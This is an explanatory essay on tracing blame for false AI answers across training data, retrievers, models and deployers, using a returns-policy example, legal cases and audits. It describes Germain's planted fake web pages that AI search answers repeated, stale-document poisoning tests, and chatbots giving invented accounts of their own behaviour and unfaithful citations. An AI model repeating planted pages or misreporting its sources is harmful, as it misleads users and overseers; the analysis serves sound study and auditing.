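# Who is to blame when an AI system states something false: the training data, the retriever, the model or the deployer

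## The parts of the system and the two questions about a false answer

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of earlier writing. Chatbots, customer-service assistants and the written summaries at the top of search pages all run on such models, and all of them sometimes make false statements. When people act on these statements and lose money or come to harm, someone has to work out what went wrong and who should answer for it. This is hard partly because the model is only one component of the product. A search component often fetches documents for it, another company may have written its instructions, and a filter may alter the text before anyone reads it.

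*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls such networks of outsourced models, data and tools "AI supply chains". According to the paper, they lack the modularity and redundancy that let engineers in other fields isolate and correct a failed part.

Suppose a retailer runs an assistant on its website. One firm supplies the model, and a search company supplies the retriever, which searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model. A customer asks how long she has to send back a coat, and the assistant answers that customers can return goods within 60 days. The limit used to be 60 days but is now 30, so the retailer refuses a refund when she returns the coat on day 45. Three things went wrong. The retailer had put up a new policy page but left the old one in the document store. The retriever ranked the old page above the current one. The model received both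 pages with their dates but based its answer on the old one.

### From the question to the screen

Before the customer types anything, the developer (the company that trains the model) runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts that text well. The model can then answer many questions without being given a document. The knowledge in its weights is no more recent than the newest training text. It may include the retailer's old policy or the 60-day policies of other shops, so the figure 60 could in principle have come from the weights rather than the old page. The developer usually chooses the training text, but not always alone. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company provides the data, another trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it (trains it further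 on narrower material) and a fourth deploys it.

The deployer is the company that offers the system to users, here the retailer. It writes the instructions that the model receives before every question, such as "answer only from the shop's own pages", and it decides which pages those are.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a system fetches documents and a model then writes an answer from them. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of the kind that companies now use. A chunker cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the search returns the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Another model, the reranker, puts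 these passages in order, and only the top ones go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer.

Any of these steps can lose the answer. In one of the team's examples, the passage that explained why the Philippines has so many typhoons referred to it only as "the country", so the search missed it. In another, the search found the passage with a defendant's prison sentence, but the reranker put it below the cut-off, so the generator never received it. A passage that makes the cut-off can still be left out when the system fits the selected passages into the model's limited input. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts this fault separately from failures of retrieval and of generation.

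The retailer's old page would pass all these steps because it is relevant. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses almost the same case, a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. The question is almost equally similar to both versions, so a retriever that relies on similarity alone cannot distinguish them.

The generator now has the instructions, the question and the passages, and must produce one answer from them. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found that this step was the weakest for questions about fast-changing facts. The two best systems they tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with web search, failed more often in reasoning over the pages than in finding them. Conflicting pages often led them to a wrong answer even when the search had returned everything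 they needed. The questions were hard by design (the makers of one set refined each question until leading models consistently failed it), so the error rates don't show how often these systems fail in everyday use.

Last, the deployer may run a filter over the draft, and it also designs the screen on which the customer reads the answer. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats correction after generation as a regular stage, in which the system compares the draft with the documents and adjusts it. Such a check might well have accepted the answer of 60 days, since one of the two documents agrees with it. Showing the source's date beside the answer might have helped the customer more.

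### Who controls which part

| Part | Usual controller | In the returns case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Model's developer |
| Instructions | Deployer | Retailer |
| Documents | Deployer, or the owners of outside websites | Retailer |
| Retriever | Deployer, or a supplier it hires | Search company |
| Writing of the answer | Developer through training, deployer through its instructions and choice of model | Mainly the model's developer |
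| Filters and display | Deployer | Retailer |

A supplier and its customer can share control of a single part. OpenAI, for example, hosts a retriever that other companies can build into their products. In an older version of the tool, OpenAI chose the ranker by default, and the software rewrote the user's query before searching. But the customer can also pick the ranker and set a minimum relevance score, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide for programmers. OpenAI's *File search* describes filters that work on labels attached to the files. The retailer could have used such a filter to exclude any page it had marked as expired.

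Sometimes one company runs nearly all of the system. The AI Overviews at the top of Google's results come from a customised version of Google's Gemini model, which Google runs together with its existing ranking systems and its own index of the web. Google is both developer and deployer, so there can be no dispute between the two. The pages in the index still belong to other people, and Google advises site owners to check their pages for errors and update them when information changes.

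When different firms hold the parts, each firm also knows different things. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limits of their models but not how others will use them, while deployers, often smaller and less expert, adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may know nothing about faults further up the chain. Some risks arise only when two firms' components interact, so neither firm would find them by testing its own component. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", from earlier work by Cobbe and others, to describe how little a company can see of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with.

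Legal terms do not quite match everyday ones. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a "provider" as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A retailer that builds an assistant on someone else's model can therefore be both, and its customer is neither. The Austrian regulator RTR notes that it makes no difference whose model is used. Reed and colleagues find the Act's wording unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model for a particular use.

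### Three ways for an answer to fail

An answer often contains several claims, and each needs its own verdict. A claim is one assertion that someone can check. It may be false about the world, or it may lack support in the documents that the system supplied. A passage supports a claim if a careful reader would agree that the passage says it. A document that supports a claim may itself be false.

An answer can be false, unsupported by the assistant's input, or both. Sixty days is false, but the old page supports it, so a person who checks the answer against that page alone will find nothing wrong. If the assistant had written 45 days, a figure on neither page, the claim would have been both false and unsupported. If it had written 30 days with neither page in its input, the claim would have been true but unsupported, and the figure would have come from luck or from the model's weights.

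Researchers often call all of this hallucination. Zhao and colleagues use the word for answers that are factually wrong, that lack support in the references or that contradict them, and they have a further category for answers that were once correct but are now obsolete. The 60-day answer belongs in that last category, but an investigator can't tell from the label whether the model's training or the shop's files were out of date. Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the documents from their classification, so it doesn't cover the retailer's leftover page.

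Whether an answer is false also depends on the date. Hu and colleagues had to set aside cases in which the benchmark's reference answer was wrong, rather than the system's. In 86% of these cases, the reference answer had been right when it was recorded, but the facts or the source pages had since changed. The retailer's assistant would also have been right if it had given the same answer before the policy changed.

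### What made it false, and who must answer for it

A false output raises two questions that people often confuse. The causal question is what made the output false. The question of responsibility is who must answer for it to the person it harmed. Even a complete answer to the first may not settle the second.

To decide what caused a false statement, lawyers in English-speaking countries start from the but-for test. A fault is a but-for cause of the statement if the system would not have made the statement without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant test for what lawyers call cause in fact. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 job discrimination case, the US Supreme Court said the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*).

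In the coat example, if the old page were removed from the store, only the current page would reach the model, which would then very probably write 30 days. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that the models they tested followed an up-to-date document in 97 to 100% of trials. So the leftover page passes the but-for test. The model's disregard of the dates passes too, since a model that went by them would have written 30. The ranking is less certain, because both pages would still reach the model if their order were reversed, and we can't tell from the facts alone which figure it would then give. An event can have several but-for causes, but the test gives the wrong result under overdetermination, where either of two faults would have been enough alone.

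Technical studies that blame a single part of the system add a rule for choosing it. The human annotators in Leung and colleagues' study assigned each error to the earliest stage where something went wrong, which in the returns case is the ranking. The team's automatic classifier starts from the last stage and blames the generator whenever it had received enough of the right material, so in the returns case it would blame the model. The classifier and the annotators agreed on the stage in only 57.8% of cases, though the different rules may not be the only reason.

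Responsibility depends on duties, control and promises as well as on causes. Suppose a former employee noticed the old page and told nobody. Telling someone would have prevented the false answer, so her silence is also a but-for cause. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anglo-American law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm unless something such as an undertaking creates a duty to act. A party with a duty can also be liable without having been careless. *AI and liability* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary of a statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, gives the example of hospitals, which cannot delegate their duty to treat patients safely. A hospital is likely to be liable if an AI causes the harm the hospital had to guard against, even if the hospital was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. The Taskforce concluded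 that the assistant itself cannot be liable, because an AI is not a legal person.

That leaves the three companies, and each has a reasonable argument that it is not to blame. The retailer can say that it published the right policy, dated both pages and paid two specialist firms to find and read them.

The search company can answer that its retriever did deliver the current page, and that the retailer kept two contradictory policies in its document store without marking either as withdrawn. Ahmed and colleagues provide some support for this defence. They tested a reranker that favours recent documents, using sets of one current and two outdated texts. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated texts fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates the gain was small, and wrong dates could move the outdated text up the list. The retailer will reply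 that its policies were accurately dated.

The model's developer can say that the model followed the document at the top of the list, and that the retailer may have instructed it to. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, adding one outdated document made a Llama model get 30% of the questions it had answered correctly without it wrong, and a Qwen model 37%. An instruction to follow the document raised those figures to 66% and 75%. Dates alone helped little, but when the text explicitly stated when the old advice stopped applying, the larger Qwen model gave the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. An expiry line on the old page might therefore have prevented the mistake, and only the retailer could have written it. The evidence fits this case only loosely, because the tests gave the models one document at a time rather than two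 dated pages together. The retailer can reply that any shop clerk with both pages would have followed the later one, and that a developer who knows its model is poor at this ought to warn the firms that buy it.

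## Securing the record of what the system did

All three defences depend on what happened when the assistant answered: which pages the retriever returned and in what order, what the retailer had instructed the model to do, and what the customer read. These facts are easy to lose. The retailer will probably delete the old page as soon as someone notices it, the developer may replace the model, and the assistant may answer the same question correctly the next day. An investigator therefore has to secure the record before testing any theory of the cause.

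Many of the later tests use replay, which means running the recorded query again, either under the same conditions or with one stated change. If the change is to remove, repair or replace one part of the system, the test is a component ablation. Each test needs a different piece of the record.

| Record | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Exact query and earlier conversation | Any faithful replay; the user may also have supplied the false figure earlier |
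| Deployer's instructions, as they stood that day | Telling a model that ignored its instructions from one that followed bad ones |
| Retrieved passages, with full text, version and rank | Checking the answer against its sources; removing or reordering a passage |
| Model version | Replay on the same model; tracing the answer to training data, which requires the same weights |
| Sampling settings | Estimating how often the system makes the claim |
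| Filters, and the draft before filtering | Telling the model's error from one that a filter added |
| Displayed text, links and warnings | Proving what the person read and could rely on |
| Time of the answer | Deciding whether the claim was false then; matching the logs of different companies |

A query reconstructed from memory is a poor substitute for the original because deleting a comma can change a model's output, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable*. A link to a source is not enough either, because the owner can edit the page. Even a full copy of the retrieved passages shows only that the model had them in its input, not whether it used them. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a model can produce identical text whether it read a fact in a document or recalled it from training.

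A model's name may not identify its version. Providers can put a new version behind an old name without announcing it, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which mentions a "system_fingerprint" field that OpenAI offers to help customers track such changes. A deployer should store that field with every answer and keep its own copy of the conversation, because the provider may not keep one for long. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a feature, in beta since November 2026, that stores a conversation on Anthropic's servers so that the customer only has to send new messages. Anthropic deletes the conversation within an hour of its last use.

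### Why one rerun proves little

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. If the assistant has a 30% chance of writing "60 days", a single rerun will give a different answer 70% of the time. The retailer could show a court a correct answer from a rerun in good faith, but it would be almost no evidence of what the assistant originally wrote.

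The same prompt often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order affects the sum because computers round at each step. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, but subtracting the huge number from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Such differences can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally likely. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero.

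How much outputs vary between repeated runs depends on the model and the settings. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Such a study would count "two months" and "60 days" as different outputs, but an investigator should usually count them as the same false claim. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8. False figures whose tokens fall in that middle range are therefore the hardest to reproduce on demand.

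Fixing the random seed, the number that initializes random sampling, removes only some of the variation between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling but not the numerical effects of the server. A company that runs its own model can remove those too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that gives repeatable results with an average slowdown of about 34%. But 20 identical answers from such a server count as only one observation, and that answer may differ from the one the customer got.

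The replay should use the original temperature, since a lower one changes the rate being measured. The investigator cannot always set the temperature, however. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, tells its customers that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting.

### Six out of twenty, and none out of twenty

Suppose the investigator has the full record, restores the old page to a copy of the document store and runs the customer's query 20 times. The assistant writes 60 days in six of them. The observed rate is 30%, but 20 runs are few, and the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, uses for the error rates of six models. For an observed share p in n runs, its limits are

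(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 20 the interval runs from about 15% to 52%. That is enough to show that the error was no freak, and it gives a baseline for later tests that change one part. It is not enough to say whether the assistant misleads one customer in six or one in two. With 60 false answers in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%.

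If none of the 20 reruns contains the claim, the upper limit becomes z²/(n + z²), or about 16%. The rate under these conditions is then probably below 16%, but it may not be zero. A system that made the false claim 5% of the time would still produce 20 clean runs about 36% of the time, and if it answered 100,000 such questions a year, it would give about 5,000 false answers. Bringing the upper limit down to 1% would take about 380 clean runs.

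Twenty reruns that don't produce the false answer would not prove that the customer invented her screenshot. The answer may have been rare, or the system may have changed since she used it. If the retailer has since deleted the old page, the reruns test only the repaired system.

The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent. Lee's models had to match three texts to three authors in each session, so one wrong match forced another. Lee tested whole sessions against chance rather than single matches. An investigator faces a similar problem if 20 requests sent within a minute run under the same server load, or if the system stores the first answer and repeats it. Spreading the runs over several hours and starting a new conversation each time help with both problems.

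### Splitting the answer into claims

Before counting false claims, an investigator has to identify the claims in the answer. For example, "Yes, you can send it back within 60 days, and we'll refund the full price to your card" contains at least three, about the deadline, the refund amount and the method of payment. The investigator rewrites each claim to stand alone, replacing the pronouns and adding the date. The first becomes "On the day of the answer, this retailer accepted coats up to 60 days after purchase." Each claim then needs evidence from outside the assistant, such as the terms in the customer's order confirmation.

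The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a program, FENCE, that sorts claims into supported, contradictory and unverified. An investigator shouldn't treat unverified claims as false, since the right evidence may not have turned up yet. A claim labelled contradictory may also be true, if the document it contradicts is wrong.

Claims about what other people have reported need to be split further, so that each part can be checked separately. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, is suing Google over statements by its chatbots, including that he took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), states that he was in Tennessee that day and that the chatbots cited articles that do not exist. If a chatbot writes that a newspaper reported that he was at the riot, an investigator needs to check whether the article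 exists, whether it reports this, and whether he was there. Finding that the article does not exist answers the first two questions, but the third still requires evidence of where he was.

Courts can also rule claim by claim. In LG München I (2026), a publishing house asked a regional court in Munich to prohibit ten statements in Google AI Overviews that linked the publisher and its subsidiary to fraud. The court prohibited eight, including the claim that the publisher lured customers into subscription traps, and rejected the request for the other two.

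### Who holds the record

The Munich publishers' only record of what the system had displayed was three dated screen captures, two from January 2026 and one from February, after their lawyers had complained. Google argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition because, after a revision through machine learning, nobody could retrieve the text in that form. Relying on the captures, the court still granted the publishers most of the order they sought. It did not need the exact search query because the captures identified the statements precisely enough.

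They would have been far from enough for a causal investigation. They might show which sources the overview had linked, but not what else the retriever had found, how it had ranked the results, or what instructions the model had received. In the returns case, three companies would each hold some of these facts, and the customer would probably have only a single screenshot. She can help her case a little by saving the whole conversation and the linked pages, repeating the question several times that day, and asking the retailer in writing to preserve its logs. To get the rest, she would need the companies' cooperation or a court order for disclosure.

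The EU's AI Act will require logging for some AI systems, those it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep any logs they control for a suitable period, generally at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

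A shop's returns assistant would not normally count as high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but does not explicitly require them to contain the full query or the retrieved passages. Six months is also short for a dispute. The statements in Starbuck's complaint date from August to October 2025, and the court didn't rule on Google's motion to dismiss until July 2026. The Act also doesn't give the injured person a right to the logs. LG München I interpreted it as providing only for a complaint to the supervisory authority, alongside any remedies under other laws.

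### The chatbot's own explanation

People who have no logs often ask the chatbot why it made the mistake. Starbuck's complaint relies heavily on replies to such questions. According to the complaint, Gemini wrote that its false statements came from a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically, and that it had delivered them to 2,843,917 users. The complaint does not include the prompts that produced these replies.

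Gemini's statements about its own design matter because Starbuck, as a public figure, must prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the claims about him were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. Gemini's account could make this much easier to prove. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) allowed the argument to stand for now, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim is possible and draws inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out that Gemini can examine its own design and had reported it accurately. He left the theory open to review once the parties have exchanged evidence. Google suspects that the prompts were manipulative.

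In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), the law professor Eugene Volokh calls the supposed admissions red herrings and doubts that they are evidence of the facts. The complaint supports this view. When Starbuck asked Bard, Gemini's predecessor, whether it had lied about him, it replied that it had and that Google had apologised to him. According to the complaint, Google had not. A model can also produce a precise number, such as the figure of 2,843,917, as easily as a round one. It could have had access to the real number only if Google's system had supplied usage data, and a log of that conversation would show whether it did.

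Research gives more general reasons to be cautious about a model's explanation of its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to information about that process, and that the explanation can change from run to run. People often find these explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Lee had six models match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and sexes, then in 603 sessions gave them the correct matches and asked what had led to their choices. Of DeepSeek V4's 114 explanations, 68 cited its own stereotyping, but it was the least accurate and most confident of the six models in the basic version of the task.

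A model's account of where its answer came from can still carry some information. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Between the two questions they altered the cache, the intermediate results a model stores as it reads and writes. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the reply. But when they copied in the stored results for the question and answer from another run that had the same question and answer but a different document, the reply matched the other run every time. The models were therefore using traces of how they had answered, not simply rereading the document.

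The same experiment shows how such a report can go wrong, because a model that had answered from memory now credited a document. The team could not tell whether the trace records that a document was available or that the model used it, and the retailer and the developer would dispute this point. The team kept only runs whose first report was the expected one, and did not test whether such reports are generally reliable in real retrieval systems.

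An investigator should therefore ask the assistant about the 60 days in the original conversation, with the documents still in place. Pasting the answer into a new chat leaves out the documents that helped shape those traces. Timing may also matter. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models identified an item's source almost perfectly in single trials, but a delay changed the pattern of their errors.

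The assistant's reply is best treated as a lead to test. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to insert a single word, such as "secretly" in a story about a man who stays late at the office, and check whether the model's decision changes and whether its explanation mentions the word. If the assistant blames the old page, the investigator can remove that page and repeat the query. If the 60 days then disappear from the answer, the evidence is the reruns rather than the assistant's explanation. Changing the input would not test Gemini's claim about the motives of Google's executives. Evidence of those motives would have to come from the company's emails, its design documents and the people who built the system.

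## Checking the statement against the sources it cites

Many assistants put links or numbered references beside their claims. A citation is easier to test than a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour, because anyone can open the page and read it. Suppose the retailer's assistant had linked its 60-day answer to the old returns page. If the customer followed the link and found the 60 days there, she would have good evidence that the page was out of date. She would have much weaker evidence that the page caused the mistake, because the model could have got the figure from somewhere else.

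### Two judgments for each claim

For each claim, the investigator opens the passage that the assistant cited, preferably the copy in the log. The investigator first judges whether the passage supports the claim, then uses outside evidence to judge whether the passage is true. The old returns page supports the assistant's claim but is false.

Whether a source supports a statement often depends on small differences of wording. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union and BBC study of AI answers about the news, has many examples. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". It also credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the cited article named the right speaker. A program that only searched the article for the remark and for Zelensky's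 name might well have found both and so missed the error.

A page that was true when written can also become misleading later, through no fault of its author. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", and cited a BBC article from 2006.

| What the check finds | Suspects | Whom it clears |
|---|---|---|
| Passage supports the claim but was never true | The page's author; whoever admitted the page to the collection or ranked it highly | Provisionally, the model |
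| Passage supports the claim but is out of date | Whoever keeps the collection; the retriever; the model, if it could see the date | An outside author who was right at the time |
| Passage contradicts the claim | The model, or a filter that changed its draft | The page's author; the retriever, if the log shows that this passage reached the model |
| Passage contradicts itself | The page's author; the model, for hiding the conflict | Nobody |
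| Passage does not mention the point | The model; another document that it read but did not cite; the retriever, if it missed a better page | The cited page's author |
| Cited page does not exist | The model, for the link; the deployer, for showing it unchecked | The supposed publisher |
| No citation | Nobody yet; the investigator needs the logged passages | Nobody |

The sources cited for a single answer can have different faults. A Google AI Overview stated that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but it opened on May 11, 1986. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, the overview linked to three pages. A Facebook post by Marley's daughter did not mention the opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both 1986 and 1987. Wikipedia is the most likely source of the error, but the model would still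 have had to choose the wrong one of its two dates.

The third row needs the most care. Another overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him among 165 inductees. The model may have misread the site, or it may never have received the passage with Ma's name, because a retriever delivers passages rather than whole websites. Only the log could show whether the model received that passage.

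A dead link is also ambiguous, because the page may have been removed or may never have existed. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT gave the broadcasters links that looked credible but led to pages that had never existed, some on the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted an article. An investigator should ask the publisher or check a web archive before blaming the model for inventing the address.

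### A page written to deceive

In early 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily a false page could get into AI answers. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, inventing a championship in South Dakota and ranking himself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the story within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write, and that Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT accepted it but Anthropic's Claude did not.

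The cause is unusually clear here. Germain had only just made up the contest, so it could not have been in any model's training data. Without his page, no chatbot would have described the contest, which makes the page a but-for cause of the false answers and puts it in the first row of the table. This does not absolve Google and OpenAI, which chose to let their systems answer from the open web and accept one man's website as enough. Claude's refusal suggests that a system can avoid the mistake, but doesn't show how. Claude may have judged the page unreliable, or it may never have fetched it.

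Google's spokesperson replied that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve searches nobody would really make. The second point is fair for the hot dog example, but Germain also found AI answers that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product and on sponsored content about personal finance.

Germain planted a second page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. During the Scientific American interview, the host searched for them, and the AI Overview described two of the officers he had invented. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article naming herself the winner of another contest, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still gave the title to Germain. He suspects that more pages mentioned his victory by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. An investigator who finds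 five pages that agree should therefore trace each to its origin, because all five may come from a single page.

### Checking by machine

A person can check the handful of claims in one dispute, but not the thousands in an audit. An automated checker splits an answer into claims and has a model judge whether the cited text supports each one. Simple checkers answer only yes or no, while HallOumi++, built by the AI company Oumi, has further labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge". These labels can distinguish an invented refund deadline from an uncited remark that Paris is in France, whereas a simple checker would mark both as unsupported.

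The checkers make mistakes too. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that a person rechecked the program's verdicts on 25 overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At the study's average of three claims per overview, that is about two mistakes in 75 claims. Webb does not explain whether a false negative is an unsupported claim that the checker passed or a supported one that it rejected, so we can't tell which way the mistakes bias the results. All 25 overviews had answered the question correctly, and the checker's error rate could be quite different on wrong answers, which are the ones that end up in disputes.

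A checker's score is also weak evidence of which part of the system failed. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, examined the faithfulness score of RAGAS, a toolkit for grading RAG systems, on 500 questions. The score is supposed to measure how well the model keeps to its documents, yet it moved about as much when the retrieval changed as when the generation changed. Guo proves that diagnosing a pipeline of several stages requires at least as many independent measures as there are stages, so a single score is not enough. A low score for the retailer's assistant would be a reason to open the logs, but it would not be evidence against the model's developer.

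### Audits of products in use

Oumi tested AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with reference answers. For each question, a program ran a Google search and saved the overview and the text behind its links. GPT-5 compared the overview with the reference answer, and HallOumi++ compared every claim with the linked text. Across 4,326 searches per round, accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

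The test of support covers the 1,609 questions for which the program could retrieve all the linked passages. Of the overviews for these questions, 9% got the answer wrong, 39% got it right with every claim supported, and 52% got it right but made at least one unsupported claim. Overall, the links supported 67% of the claims. The newer model did worse on support. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but correct answers with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%.

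Missing support is therefore a poor sign that an answer is false. If a checker flagged every overview with an unsupported claim, at least 86% of the flagged overviews would have answered the question correctly. In the wrong overviews, the links supported about half of the claims. Some of the extra, unsupported claims in the "correct" overviews may have been false, since Oumi checked only the answer to the question against a reference.

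Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Webb answers the first objection by noting that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version of it are within about three percentage points of each other. The second objection is harder to answer, because the questions are deliberately hard and one wrong answer in ten is therefore not the error rate of an ordinary search. Webb also acknowledges a difficulty for investigators, which is that nobody outside Google knows exactly what text the model received. It may have read more of each page than the linked passage, or pages that the overview did not link at all. "Unsupported" in this study therefore means only that a reader who follows the links will not find the claim there, and the model did not necessarily invent it.

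The EBU and BBC study used human reviewers instead. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions and rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had accuracy problems. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotation.

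Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it named a source that readers could not verify, typically by crediting a broadcaster while linking to another site or to nothing. When Canada's CBC asked it about the Los Angeles fires, it attributed its explanation to CBC News but listed five sources, none from CBC.

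The design may have encouraged this. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini only appeared to comply. The raters also worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were asked to use, and some of these, including CBC/Radio-Canada, are suing OpenAI. The results are also old, since Gemini was then running on 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT on GPT-4o, both long since replaced. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant problems had already dropped from 51% in its first round, in December 2024, to 37% in this one. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026, but the examples still illustrate many of the ways a citation can fail.

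### Citations attached afterwards

Suppose now that the citation passes. The old returns page sits under the 60-day answer, supports it and is out of date, so the table points to the retailer. The retailer can reply that the figure came from the model's weights, and that the model linked the old page only because it happened to agree. The customer's screen would look the same either way. (The Munich court also compared Google's overview with the pages it linked, but to decide whose statement the overview was, which does not require knowing what the model used.)

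A citation is faithful if the model used the cited passage to produce the claim, rather than attaching it afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions: the model received the passage, the passage supports the claim, and the passage had a causal effect on the claim. A checker can confirm the first condition from the log and the second by reading the passage, but neither the log nor the passage can establish the third. Some systems write the whole answer and then run a separate search for pages to cite, so their citations are not evidence of what caused the claims. Others write the answer and citations together, and those citations may or may not be faithful.

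Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the second type, Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered a question from five passages. The researchers then copied a few words of its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and asked again. Adding a few words to an unrelated passage doesn't make it a source, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words. When the model repeated its statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was a random one, and 57% of the time if the passage was relevant to the question but the model had not cited it before.

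The paper's experiment measured how often a planted phrase could attract a citation under the most favourable conditions. The abstract describes this result as a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", which makes it sound as though more than half of ordinary citations are unfaithful, a rate the experiment did not measure.

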